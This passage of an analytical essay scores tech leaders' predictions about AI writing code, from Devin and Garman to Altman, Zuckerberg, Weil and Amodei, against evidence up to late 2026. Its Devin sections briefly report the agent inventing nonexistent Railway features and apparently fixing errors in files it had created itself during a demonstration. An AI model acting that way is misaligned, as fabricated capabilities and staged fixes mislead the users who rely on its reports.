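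SWE-bench scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. The models had probably seen these well-known projects in training, which may raise their scores. But some tests require the exact wording of an error message that the description leaves out, so an agent that can't see the tests has almost no chance of a perfect score. Devin solved 23 of 100 problems when Cognition showed it the tests in advance. The tests also check only whether the code behaves correctly, so a working solution gets full marks even if it is too tangled to maintain.

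Cognition made other claims that were harder for outsiders to check. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quoted the company that week as saying that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies and had "completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. In one demonstration, Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer-vision model for an Upwork job.

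About a month later, the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs published a video calling the Upwork claim a lie, as 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports. The host said the customer had asked for setup instructions, not code. He also said Devin was fixing errors in files that didn't exist in the customer's repository, which suggests that Devin had created both the files and the errors. If he is right, Devin did some programming in the demonstration but didn't do the job the customer had posted.

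### A month at Answer.AI

Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024, and customers began to publish their results. Liquid AI subscribed on the first day, and one of its employees gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application (tuliren, 2024, *Testing Devin*). Devin fully completed one task, the simplest, and partly completed another. The ten attempts cost $212.

The best-known trial took place at the research lab Answer.AI. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, recorded 20 tasks:

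| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyze existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

The first attempts went well. Devin moved data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets, and Whitaker, using only a phone, got it to build a planet tracker. The team generously counted research notes on building a chat bot as the third success, even though the sample code wasn't fully correct.

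Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, which is what many professional programmers work on every day. It often kept pursuing approaches that weren't working. One team member asked it to set up several applications in a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features that didn't exist. When asked why a setup script wasn't working, it kept examining the script, though the fault was elsewhere. In other cases it produced code so convoluted that the team gave up reading it. One person spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

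The team couldn't predict which tasks Devin would succeed at, so it was hard to use even for what it did well. Whitaker saw no niche for it. The tasks it could handle were so small that he could do them faster himself, and he expected it to fail at the larger ones that might have saved him time.

Twenty tasks is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 5% to 36%. The tasks also relied heavily on Answer.AI's own tools, which probably appeared little in Devin's training data. But the team gave Devin plenty of documentation, and Husain hadn't had the same trouble with Cursor, where a programmer can correct the AI at each step.

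Part of the problem was that people hadn't yet learned how to use an agent. By April 2025, tuliren had decided to keep the Devin subscription after all (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*, 2025). They had learned to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of the work instead of all of it, and to split large functions into smaller ones that Devin could test separately.

The Answer.AI trial is now almost two years old, and agents have improved a lot since. The feature that took 90 minutes to write by hand would probably have been too long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the month after the trial appeared and which had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. By February 2026, according to the METR figures that Dubach cites, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, so a 90-minute feature should now be routine.

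METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR notes that agents may be improving more slowly on messy tasks, so it's harder to say how a current agent would handle Answer.AI's unusual tools or a request that can't be fulfilled. But GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, and developers would be unlikely to work this way if agents still failed as often as Devin did. Developers also give agents larger jobs now. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) describes a GitHub app in which agents work on several codebases in parallel.

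Cognition still sells Devin. Amplifying ranks it sixth of 47 agents and credits it with about 161,000 pull requests in public code. Product Hunt's *Devin by Cognition* lists a June 2026 version for managing fleets of agents.

Cognition's claim came true late, at least for agents in general, if it is read charitably to mean an agent that completes tasks for an engineer to review. The claim can't be scored if taken literally, because Cognition did not say in its launch post what a "fully autonomous" software engineer would have to do without human help.

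### Garman's 24 months

Matt Garman became chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in June 2024 and spoke to employees that month about how AI would change their work. Business Insider reported on a leaked recording of the talk in August. Slashdot's *AWS CEO Says Most Developers Could Stop Coding Soon* quotes him as saying that "24 months from now, or some amount of time", "it's possible that most developers are not coding". He said of the timing, "I can't exactly predict where it is".

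Garman had hedged both the date and the event, but the coverage dropped some of these hedges, for example in Shibu's (2024) headline, *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don’t Code*. Virtualization Review's *AWS CEO and GitHub Agree on One Thing* (2024) reports that Business Insider itself had noted that Garman was giving advice, not warning that developers would go extinct. He argued that coding is only the language people use to talk to computers, and "not necessarily the skill in and of itself".

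Garman's prediction, as he worded it, can't be scored, because no result in June 2026 or later could prove it wrong. The version in the headlines, that most developers would have stopped coding by June 2026, is easier to test once "coding" is defined. *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding* (Lake, 2024) reports that AWS gave that figure as an average in December 2024. Dubach cites monitoring of 250,000 developers that found a median of 52 minutes a day, whereas Dohmke had told Freethink two to four hours. By AWS's figure, a developer who stopped coding entirely would free up only about an eighth of the working day.

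The evidence from mid-2026 suggests that most developers hadn't stopped writing code. Agents started 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March and just over 40% in September, so the share in June was probably in between. AI World (2026) found agents named as co-authors on only 10% of May's pull requests in a million repositories of critical open-source software. Both counts miss agents that leave no trace, and they measure pull requests rather than developers. Still, both shares should have been much higher if most developers had stopped writing code. The headline version of the prediction had not come true by June 2026, though it could come true late if agents' share keeps growing as fast as it did that summer.

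### Right about the direction

| Claim | Whose code or work | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke, 2022: up to 80% | Programmers using Copilot | 2027 | Still open |
| Dohmke, 2023: 80% "by Copilot" | Not stated | No date | Not scorable |
| Mostaque: no programmers | Everyone's | Spring 2028 | Still open |
| Cognition: completes tasks for review | Not stated | March 2024 | Met late |
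| Cognition: "fully autonomous" engineer | Not stated | March 2024 | Not scorable |
| Garman, as spoken | "Most developers" | 2026 "or some amount of time" | Not scorable |
| Garman, in the headlines | Most developers | June 2026 | Not met |

None of these claims came true on time, but only the version of Garman's remark that ran in headlines has clearly failed. The speakers mostly avoided failure because they were vague about who or what their claims covered and set distant or loose deadlines. They all correctly expected AI to take over much more of the work of programming.

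Husain, Flath and Whitaker described Devin far more accurately in January 2025 than Cognition had at the launch. They limited their conclusion to the present, writing that they would stick with other tools "for now". But a manager who took their results as a guide to 2026 would have been less prepared than one who had believed Cognition's advertising.

But these predictions were of little use to anyone who needed a date. A student starting a four-year computing degree in autumn 2023 could learn from Dohmke and Mostaque that AI would write more of the world's code, but not whether this would happen before graduation. The two men disagreed about whether there would be a job afterwards.

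## The predictions for 2025: agents that join the workforce and replace mid-level engineers

In early 2025, several insiders named a year in their predictions. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* (2025) that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". By mid-March, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had predicted an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's job, Kevin Weil of OpenAI had predicted that AI would overtake human programmers, and Amodei had made his 90% prediction.

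Altman's sentence would be hard to prove wrong. "May" allows for no agents arriving, "first" means a handful would be enough, and the quotation marks around "join the workforce" suggest that he didn't mean it quite literally. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that he had told fans to lower their expectations, though he was answering rumors that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. In a talk in Tokyo early that year, he said a coding agent still needed a lot of research.

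### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sounded more confident when he said on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid level engineer". The Nigerian news site TheCable reported this as a prediction that AI would soon replace mid-level engineers at Meta, but the sentence it quotes describes what the AI could do and doesn't mention job losses. Zuckerberg also expected such an AI to be expensive to run at first, as Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg Predicts AI Might Replace Mid-Level Engineers In 2025* notes.

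Zuckerberg was more careful with investors. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), held on 29 January, he said he expected 2025 to be the year "when it becomes possible to build an AI engineering agent" with a mid-level engineer's abilities. In 19 days, his prediction had weakened from having such an AI to being able to build one. When an analyst asked about the year's plans, he said he didn't expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development" in 2025, but he thought the year would prepare for "a much more dramatic change in '26 and beyond". *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) included his caveat about timing.

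There is no agreed test for whether an AI can work as a mid-level engineer. The closest available measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, which was still only about five hours at the deadline. An engineer who failed half of all five-hour tasks would not keep a mid-level job for long, because projects can take weeks. The podcast prediction had therefore not come true on time. But Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled that horizon in February, and by May the longest horizons were beyond what METR could measure reliably. If the prediction is only about coding ability, it came true during 2026.

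The version Zuckerberg gave investors may even have come true on time, because Anthropic must have done much of the work on Opus 4.6 in 2025. But it is a weak claim, because disproving it would require showing that no company could have built such an agent.

It's less clear that Meta had its own AI engineer. Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI program in the summer of 2025 and brought in Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he told investors that Meta would start shipping models over the coming months and that he expected the first ones to be "good". Meta's engineers may well have been using other companies' agents by then, but Zuckerberg had described Meta as one of the companies building them.

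### Half of development, and most of the code

Zuckerberg made two more predictions in late April 2025. At LlamaCon, a Meta developer conference, he asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. Nadella gave a rough estimate and asked the same about Meta. Zuckerberg didn't have a figure, GeekWire (2025) reports, but he bet that "in the next year, probably, I don't know, maybe half the development" would be done by AI.

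The other prediction comes from *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts". He meant an agent rather than autocomplete, one that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team".

"These efforts" were research on Llama, Meta's family of AI models. Patel's headline refers instead to most of Meta's code, which would include the code for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The LlamaCon bet probably had the same narrow scope, because in the transcript published by The Manila Times, Zuckerberg makes it while explaining that Meta wants to build an AI engineer to advance Llama.

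The bet expired in April 2026, and the 18 months ended that October. Neither prediction can be scored, because Meta doesn't seem to have published the share of its AI research code that AI wrote, in 2025 or since. If it did so now, a scorer would still have to decide whether code written at Meta Superintelligence Labs counts as Llama research. The bet is also ambiguous because "development" could include planning, testing and review as well as code.

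Both predictions had probably come true by December 2026, since Google was already reporting 75% even with its enormous older codebase. But outsiders would find it almost impossible to check whether the agent's code was better than a very good colleague's, as predicted.

### The 99% that Weil didn't predict

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, has been credited with a bolder prediction than he made. In March 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted the description of a video interview, which says he made the "shocking prediction" that "coding will be fully automated THIS YEAR".

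Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025) gives the actual exchange. One of the interviewers, Varun Mayya, cited Anthropic for the idea that AI would automate 99% of functional code by 2027, and asked Weil for a realistic date. Weil said he would be surprised if it took until 2027 and expected it sooner. The 99% figure came from Mayya's question, and Weil's answer is consistent with any date up to the end of 2026.

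Weil did name 2025 in Business Today's *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'* (2025), but as the year when AI would pass humans for good, "at least by competitive coding benchmarks". A moment later he left out that qualification and said that AI would get better than humans "at programming forever", so he is partly to blame for the video's description. He still expected people to decide which problems were worth solving and to manage "AI employees" that did much of the basic work.

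The version in the video description had failed by December 2025. It was still false a year later, when most pull requests on GitHub showed no visible sign that an agent had written the first draft. Weil's own answer to Mayya has until the end of December 2026 to come true. It will almost certainly fail too, on any ordinary reading of 99%, because undetected agents couldn't have drafted all of those pull requests.

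### The best competitive programmer in the world

Weil and Altman both based their predictions about competitive programming on rankings. Weil said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, ranked about millionth among the world's competitive programmers, that the full o1 ranked in the top thousand, and that o3, which OpenAI was about to release, ranked 175th. Altman described similar progress in his Tokyo talk, but put the second model in the top 10,000. He said that an internal model was already about 50th, and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

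These contests have since tested the prediction:

| Contest | Human competitors | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division, summer 2025 | 12 finalists | OpenAI second |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 | 330 school students | OpenAI sixth |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), September 2025 | 139 university teams | OpenAI first |
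| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 804 entrants | Sakana AI first |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, both divisions, July 2026 | 12 finalists in the algorithm division | OpenAI first in both |

AtCoder holds its finals in Tokyo every year. Contestants in the heuristic division try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended problem, while those in the algorithm division must find exact, efficient solutions to difficult mathematical problems. OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding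 competition* (2026).

The ICPC finals took place on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11 and Google's system 10. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which the public could already use, produced correct answers to 11 problems, and an experimental model chose which answers to submit. The experimental model solved the last problem itself, on the ninth submission.

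The ICPC is a contest for students, though, and other results from 2025 suggest that the world's best programmers were still ahead. On 14 December the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests with an agent that used models from OpenAI and Google. But the agent's rating over all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active users.

Taken literally, the prediction that AI would be the best competitive programmer by the end of 2025 was wrong. AI became the best in July 2026, when OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. In the heuristic division, the organizers had picked a problem meant to favor people, and Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every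 human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It solved all five problems, including two that no human solved. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said they couldn't have solved most of them six months earlier, which would have been January 2026, just after the prediction's deadline.

On a generous reading, "number one" means first place in any leading contest, and the ICPC result fulfilled the prediction almost four months before the deadline.

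On the literal reading, Altman and Weil were both wrong about the same thing by seven months, but Weil should lose more points because he sounded more confident. If Altman's "maybe" means 50%, he loses one bit under a logarithmic score. Weil said "I think" but also "forever" and "there's no going back". If his wording implies 90% confidence, he loses 3.3 bits.

### Why a contest is easier to score than a job

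Contest organizers choose the problems, the time limit and the rule for winning in advance, which settles most of what a scorer needs. At the ICPC, an official judge evaluated OpenAI's submissions in parallel with the students', so nobody had to argue about what counted as solved. Altman and Weil left open only which contest they meant, and that still led to two verdicts. To score "join the workforce", someone has to decide which jobs count, how much of a job an agent must do, how well, and at how many companies.

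The features that make contests easy to score also make them a poor guide to professional work. A contest problem comes with a complete description, and Psyho describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. The hard part of a programmer's job may instead be finding out what a customer wants or where an old program goes wrong.

Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on a four-hour contest, or about $325 an hour. Its agent made 2,654 calls to an OpenAI model and 2,119 to a Google one. The cost fits Zuckerberg's warning that an AI engineer would be expensive at first.

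### Newport's case

A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the agents hadn't arrived. Newport thinks Altman meant that people would assign projects to an agent as they would to an employee. He also quotes Weil's promise that ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

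Newport accepts that coding agents had become impressive, but argues that their skill didn't carry over to other work as the industry had expected. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had talked of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. But no other kind of work got an equivalent of Claude Code, and OpenAI's general-purpose product, ChatGPT Agent, wasn't close to taking over major parts of people's jobs. In one of Newport's examples, it spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

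One bad session doesn't prove much, since any product has some. A comment from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, is stronger evidence. He said there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry". He expected agents to take a decade rather than a year, so he disagreed with Altman about the speed of progress but not its direction.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, went further and told Newport that the technology would never deliver on these promises. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. But a correct forecast about one year lends little support to his claim that the technology will never deliver.

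Newport also gets a date wrong, which affects his argument. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched its Codex agent that May, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on Codex, GPT-5, sycophancy postmortem* (2025). Newport says that both had become good at programming in "previous years", and that this gave the industry reason for optimism about 2025. Altman had said that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025. Two of the best candidates came out that year and are evidence for his prediction, but Newport treats them as background to it.

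### Whether coding was a big enough exception

Newport's critics can reply that agents did join one large profession, programming. By March 2026, agents were drafting 17% of new pull requests on GitHub. A developer who builds AI into software commented on Newport's post that their work was almost completely different from a few years before.

OpenAI thought the market was large enough to run a Super Bowl commercial for Codex in early 2026. In Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, the host tells two members of the Codex team that people would have expected a commercial for ChatGPT. The commercial is weaker evidence than the pull requests because it shows what OpenAI hoped to sell, not how many companies were paying.

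Another of Newport's readers suggested that coding agents came first because programming is much more structured than booking flights or negotiating over a house, which probably makes it easier to build an agent for. The reader also thought that coding agents were a better business, since they appeal to executives who want to cut costs, while an agent that uses a web browser mainly helps consumers and junior staff. Feedback probably matters too, because a coding agent can run tests that reveal a mistake within minutes, while an agent that books the wrong hotel room may get no sign of the error.

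The second half of Altman's prediction, that agents would "materially change the output of companies", is harder to defend even for coding, because pull requests aren't what a software company sells. Zuckerberg gave Patel an example from Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate experiments on how it ranks ads. The team already had more good ideas than it could test, because it lacked the computing power and each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users. More ideas from an AI wouldn't help until they were better than the ones people were already testing.

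Zuckerberg also proposed a much tougher test at LlamaCon. He said that if AI is going to cause massive increases in productivity, these should appear as major increases in GDP. He expected that to take many years, so by this standard nobody should have expected to see the change in 2025 (Newsday, 2025).

In programming, Altman was mostly right that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Developers gave them real tasks, although agents still drafted only a minority of changes at the start of 2026, and their effect on companies' output was uncertain. Newport was right about other office work in 2025, but the failures he describes involve a product from that year, so they don't show what agents can do in December 2026. Progress in other office work is also harder to measure, because most of it has no countable equivalent of the pull request.

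Newport hoped that in 2026 people would stop reacting to predictions and respond to what AI could already do. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to let an agent book a hotel today, but it would have been less useful for planning a software team, because agents' share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled in the six months after March.

| Prediction | Due | Verdict at the deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
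|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, as written: agents "may" join the workforce and change output | End of 2025 | Not scorable | Not scorable |
| Altman, read as "will": agents take on programming tasks | End of 2025 | Met on time | Met on time |
| Altman, read as "will": agents take on other office work | End of 2025 | Not met | Not scorable |
| Zuckerberg: AI with a mid-level engineer's coding ability | End of 2025 | Not met | Met late |
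| Zuckerberg: half of Llama development | April 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable |
| Zuckerberg: most code for Llama research | October 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable |
| Weil, in the video description: coding fully automated | End of 2025 | Not met | Not met |
| Weil, as spoken: coding automated before 2027 | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Still open |
| Altman and Weil, literally: best competitive programmer | End of 2025 | Not met | Met late |
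| Altman and Weil, charitably: first place in a leading contest | End of 2025 | Met on time | Met on time |

Zuckerberg told the analyst in January 2025 that AI engineers wouldn't be very widely deployed that year and that the dramatic change would start in 2026. GitHub's figures roughly match this, which makes it a better forecast than his own prediction. It isn't in the table because he gave it as a caveat to that prediction.

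## Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code

Amodei made his best-known prediction in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that programming was one area where AI was making the most progress. He said "we are not far from the world" where AI writes 90% of the code, adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code", though the programmer would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

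Amodei therefore predicted that AI's share of code would reach 90% between June and September 2025, and said it could reach "essentially all" by March 2026. "Essentially all" must mean clearly more than 90%, because he described it as the next stage. Both could happen without programmers losing their jobs, since he still expected them to decide what to build.

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That may be an undercount, because employees were copying snippets from a chatbot into their editors, and a system that traces code to its source can easily miss pasted text. Even if the true share was 20%, it would have had to more than quadruple within six months to meet Amodei's prediction.

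### What he said once the deadline arrived

In September 2025, six months after the talk, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Only the top of that range would make his prediction true. At 70%, people would still have been writing 30% of the code, three times as much as he had predicted. He also said people thought his prediction had been "falsified because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", which was a fair reply to anyone who had confused writing code with doing the whole job.

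Amodei sounded more definite in October, in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce. He recalled predicting 90% in six months, rather than three to six, and said this was "absolutely true" "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with". When Benioff began to ask whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" and added that it wasn't uniform.

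AI can write 90% of the code on many of a company's teams and still write far less than 90% of the company's code overall. Suppose a company has ten teams that produce equal amounts of code. If AI writes 90% of the code on four of them and 25% on the other six, it writes 51% of the company's code. Several news articles reported only the first half of Amodei's answer, which gave readers the impression that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

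### Greenblatt's estimate of 50%

That same month, a little over seven months after the prediction, Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim for Redwood Research. He counted code that Anthropic's employees sometimes write, or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's codebases.

Under this rule, Greenblatt excluded programs that a model writes during reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. A model may write enormous numbers of these programs, and nobody will ever use them. He also excluded code that AI mass-produces as training material, and probably scripts that someone runs once. But he included AI-written code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing the results of an experiment, as long as it was the kind of thing an employee might write. Including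 this code favors Amodei's prediction because it raises the AI-written share.

Greenblatt concluded that AI was writing around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, and "more like 50%" across the company. He thought the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if it also included every script that was at all useful, though that figure was hard to measure and depended heavily on what was counted. He didn't think most people would read Amodei's prediction as including those scripts.

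Outsiders can't check Greenblatt's 50% estimate because it appears to rest mostly on his private conversations with Anthropic employees. His public sources were Amodei's three statements and an Anthropic employee's claim at the Curve conference that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. The estimate could easily be off by ten or twenty points in either direction, but even 70% would have been clearly short of the 90% Amodei predicted.

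Greenblatt was more bothered by Amodei's answer to Benioff than by the failed prediction. Amodei had called a claim "absolutely true" that Greenblatt believed was false, then qualified it without clearly correcting the record. Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists. He pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction was right and that AI was progressing quickly, and advised readers not to put much trust in his offhand statements, even about a simple percentage. Trust matters for Anthropic in particular because, as Redwood Research notes, its plan for reducing catastrophic risks depends partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

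Greenblatt also partly defended Amodei, saying that people often misinterpret him, for example by turning "may" into a firm prediction about essentially all code. He said that someone who read the whole exchange with Benioff carefully could come away with roughly the right idea. He still trusted precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. He asked the company to publish the share of its code written by AI somewhere similarly reliable and to explain how it measured that share.

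### Whose code he meant

The most obvious objection to Greenblatt's test is that it is too lenient, because Amodei didn't say "at Anthropic" when he made the prediction in March 2025. The Information described the prediction as covering 90% of "all code". Amodei's own wording supports that reading, since he described "the world" where AI writes 90% of the code. If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin.

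Some evidence also supports the narrower reading. Amodei introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside his company. But when he defended it in October, he included other companies that Anthropic worked with. If the prediction only had to be true at some companies, it was easy to meet, because a start-up with a few engineers and no old code could have reached 90% by then.

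The opposite objection is that Anthropic is too hard a test, because software firms with more routine code may have reached 90% first. Anthropic is still a better test than a customer that outsiders could pick after seeing the results.

People have also narrowed the prediction in retelling it. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) says Amodei predicted 90% of "production code", meaning code that real users depend on. He didn't say "production". That word would have made the prediction easier to score and harder to meet by counting scripts.

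### From employees' claims to a securities filing

The evidence from Anthropic got better during 2026, though the figures don't all measure the same thing:

| Date | Months after the prediction | Share attributed to AI | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Low single digits | Merged code |
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code "written at Anthropic" |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% (Greenblatt) | Merged lines |
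| January 2026 | 10 | Over 90% | Software behind new versions of Claude |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% | Code contributions |

In January and February 2026, Anthropic employees claimed that Claude wrote nearly 100% of their code. Some of them were probably right about their own work. *When AI builds itself* quotes one employee who said in May 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months, which means they stopped around December 2025. But people who have stopped typing code are more likely to talk about it than colleagues who haven't, so these claims are weak evidence about the company's average.

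*When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that Claude's share appears to fall between January and May because the two figures count different code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more for all code, "including scripts and experimental code". The figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company could trace to Claude. Greenblatt had drawn this distinction in October 2025, but Amodei hadn't made it when he answered Benioff.

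According to the footnote, the May count is conservative for two reasons. Anthropic's system for tracing code misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that were generated automatically by other programs rather than written by people. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of merged lines and other programs generated 11%, people would have written only 9%. Leaving out the automatic code would then raise Claude's share to about 90%.

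The September figure comes from Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and the French technology site LeMagIT reported the 90% the next day. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers an amended version, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure is much stronger evidence than a remark in an interview because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in such a filing.

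The 90% figure is less precise than the May figure because Europa Press doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a commit or a pull request. The filing also gives the volume of code that each engineer contributes to the company's codebase, so lines are the most natural interpretation. If the 90% counted pull requests containing any of Claude's work, Claude's share of lines could be much lower.

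### What the remaining code can't be

Anthropic's figures for output per engineer provide a check on the shares. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, Europa Press reports more than 45 times the 2024 average.

If output is M times its 2024 level and AI writes a share s, then the code left over is (1 − s) × M. Taking the reported minimums as exact gives:

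| Code per engineer per day (2024 total = 1) | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code | 8 | 45 |
| Claude's share | 80% | 90% |
| Claude's code | 6.4 | 40.5 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 4.5 |

In the second quarter, the code not credited to Claude was 1.6 times everything an engineer had produced in 2024. The engineers can't plausibly have typed 60% more than before while also directing Claude and reviewing its work. Much of the uncredited code must therefore have come from Claude without being traced to it, or from other programs, as the footnote says.

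By the same calculation, the remainder after Claude's share in the third quarter is 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. It almost tripled in one quarter even though Claude's share went up. If engineers were still typing as much as they did in 2024, their code would be only about 2% of the total (1/45). The employees who said "nearly 100%" may therefore have been closer to the share of code that people no longer typed than the official figure was.

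The two quarters may not be comparable, however. Kwa (2026), an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, gives the earlier increases as 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A jump from 8 to 45 is far larger than any of those. Claude may have improved that much, but the definition also seems to have changed. The earlier series counts merged code, while the filing refers to code "contributed" to the codebase, which might include unmerged code.

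The group of people counted may also have changed. Kwa notes that the earlier series divides by "active contributors", meaning everyone who had written code for the company in the previous twelve months. The filing divides by engineers. If sales or policy employees had begun writing code with Claude, and Anthropic counted their code but not them, output per engineer would rise even if no engineer produced more.

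Both figures are also averages, although Anthropic describes the 8 as what the "typical engineer" does. If nine engineers produce 3 times as much as before and a tenth, running a large group of agents, produces 53 times as much, the average is 8, but the typical engineer has only tripled their output.

### When the share passed 90%

By Anthropic's own count, Claude's share of the code passed 90% sometime between May and September 2026, roughly 14 to 18 months after Amodei made his prediction. He had predicted three to six months, so this came 8 to 12 months after the end of his range.

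Greenblatt's revised forecast was better, but may also have been too early. In October 2025 he thought a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after March 2025, between December 2025 and June 2026. By the official figures, he was right only if the share passed 90% by June. But his rule covered work that employees might have done, so it arguably excludes automatically generated files. Without those files, the share would have passed 90% sooner.

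Kwa's quarterly figures also point to an earlier date. In the last quarter of 2025, total output was 2.5 times the baseline, so if people were typing as much as before, they produced 40% of the code, which is reasonably close to Greenblatt's estimate for October. If they had halved their typing by the first quarter of 2026, when output was 5.8 times the baseline, they produced only about 9%. The halving is a guess, but it shows that AI's share could have passed 90% several months before it did in Anthropic's count, though still later than Amodei predicted.

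| Prediction | Due | Verdict at the deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all code everywhere | September 2025 | Not met | Not met |
| 90% of merged code at Anthropic | September 2025 | Not met | Met late |
| 90% of useful code at Anthropic, with scripts | September 2025 | Not scorable | Met late, if not on time |
| Essentially all code, as spoken ("may") | March 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable |
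| Essentially all merged code at Anthropic, read as "will" | March 2026 | Not met | Not scorable |

The company's figure for May was low enough to rule out "essentially all" in March, even allowing for some undercounting. The last verdict changed because the figure for September, "over 90%", could mean 91% or 99%, which is too imprecise to show whether AI was writing essentially all of the code.

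### How many bits the miss cost

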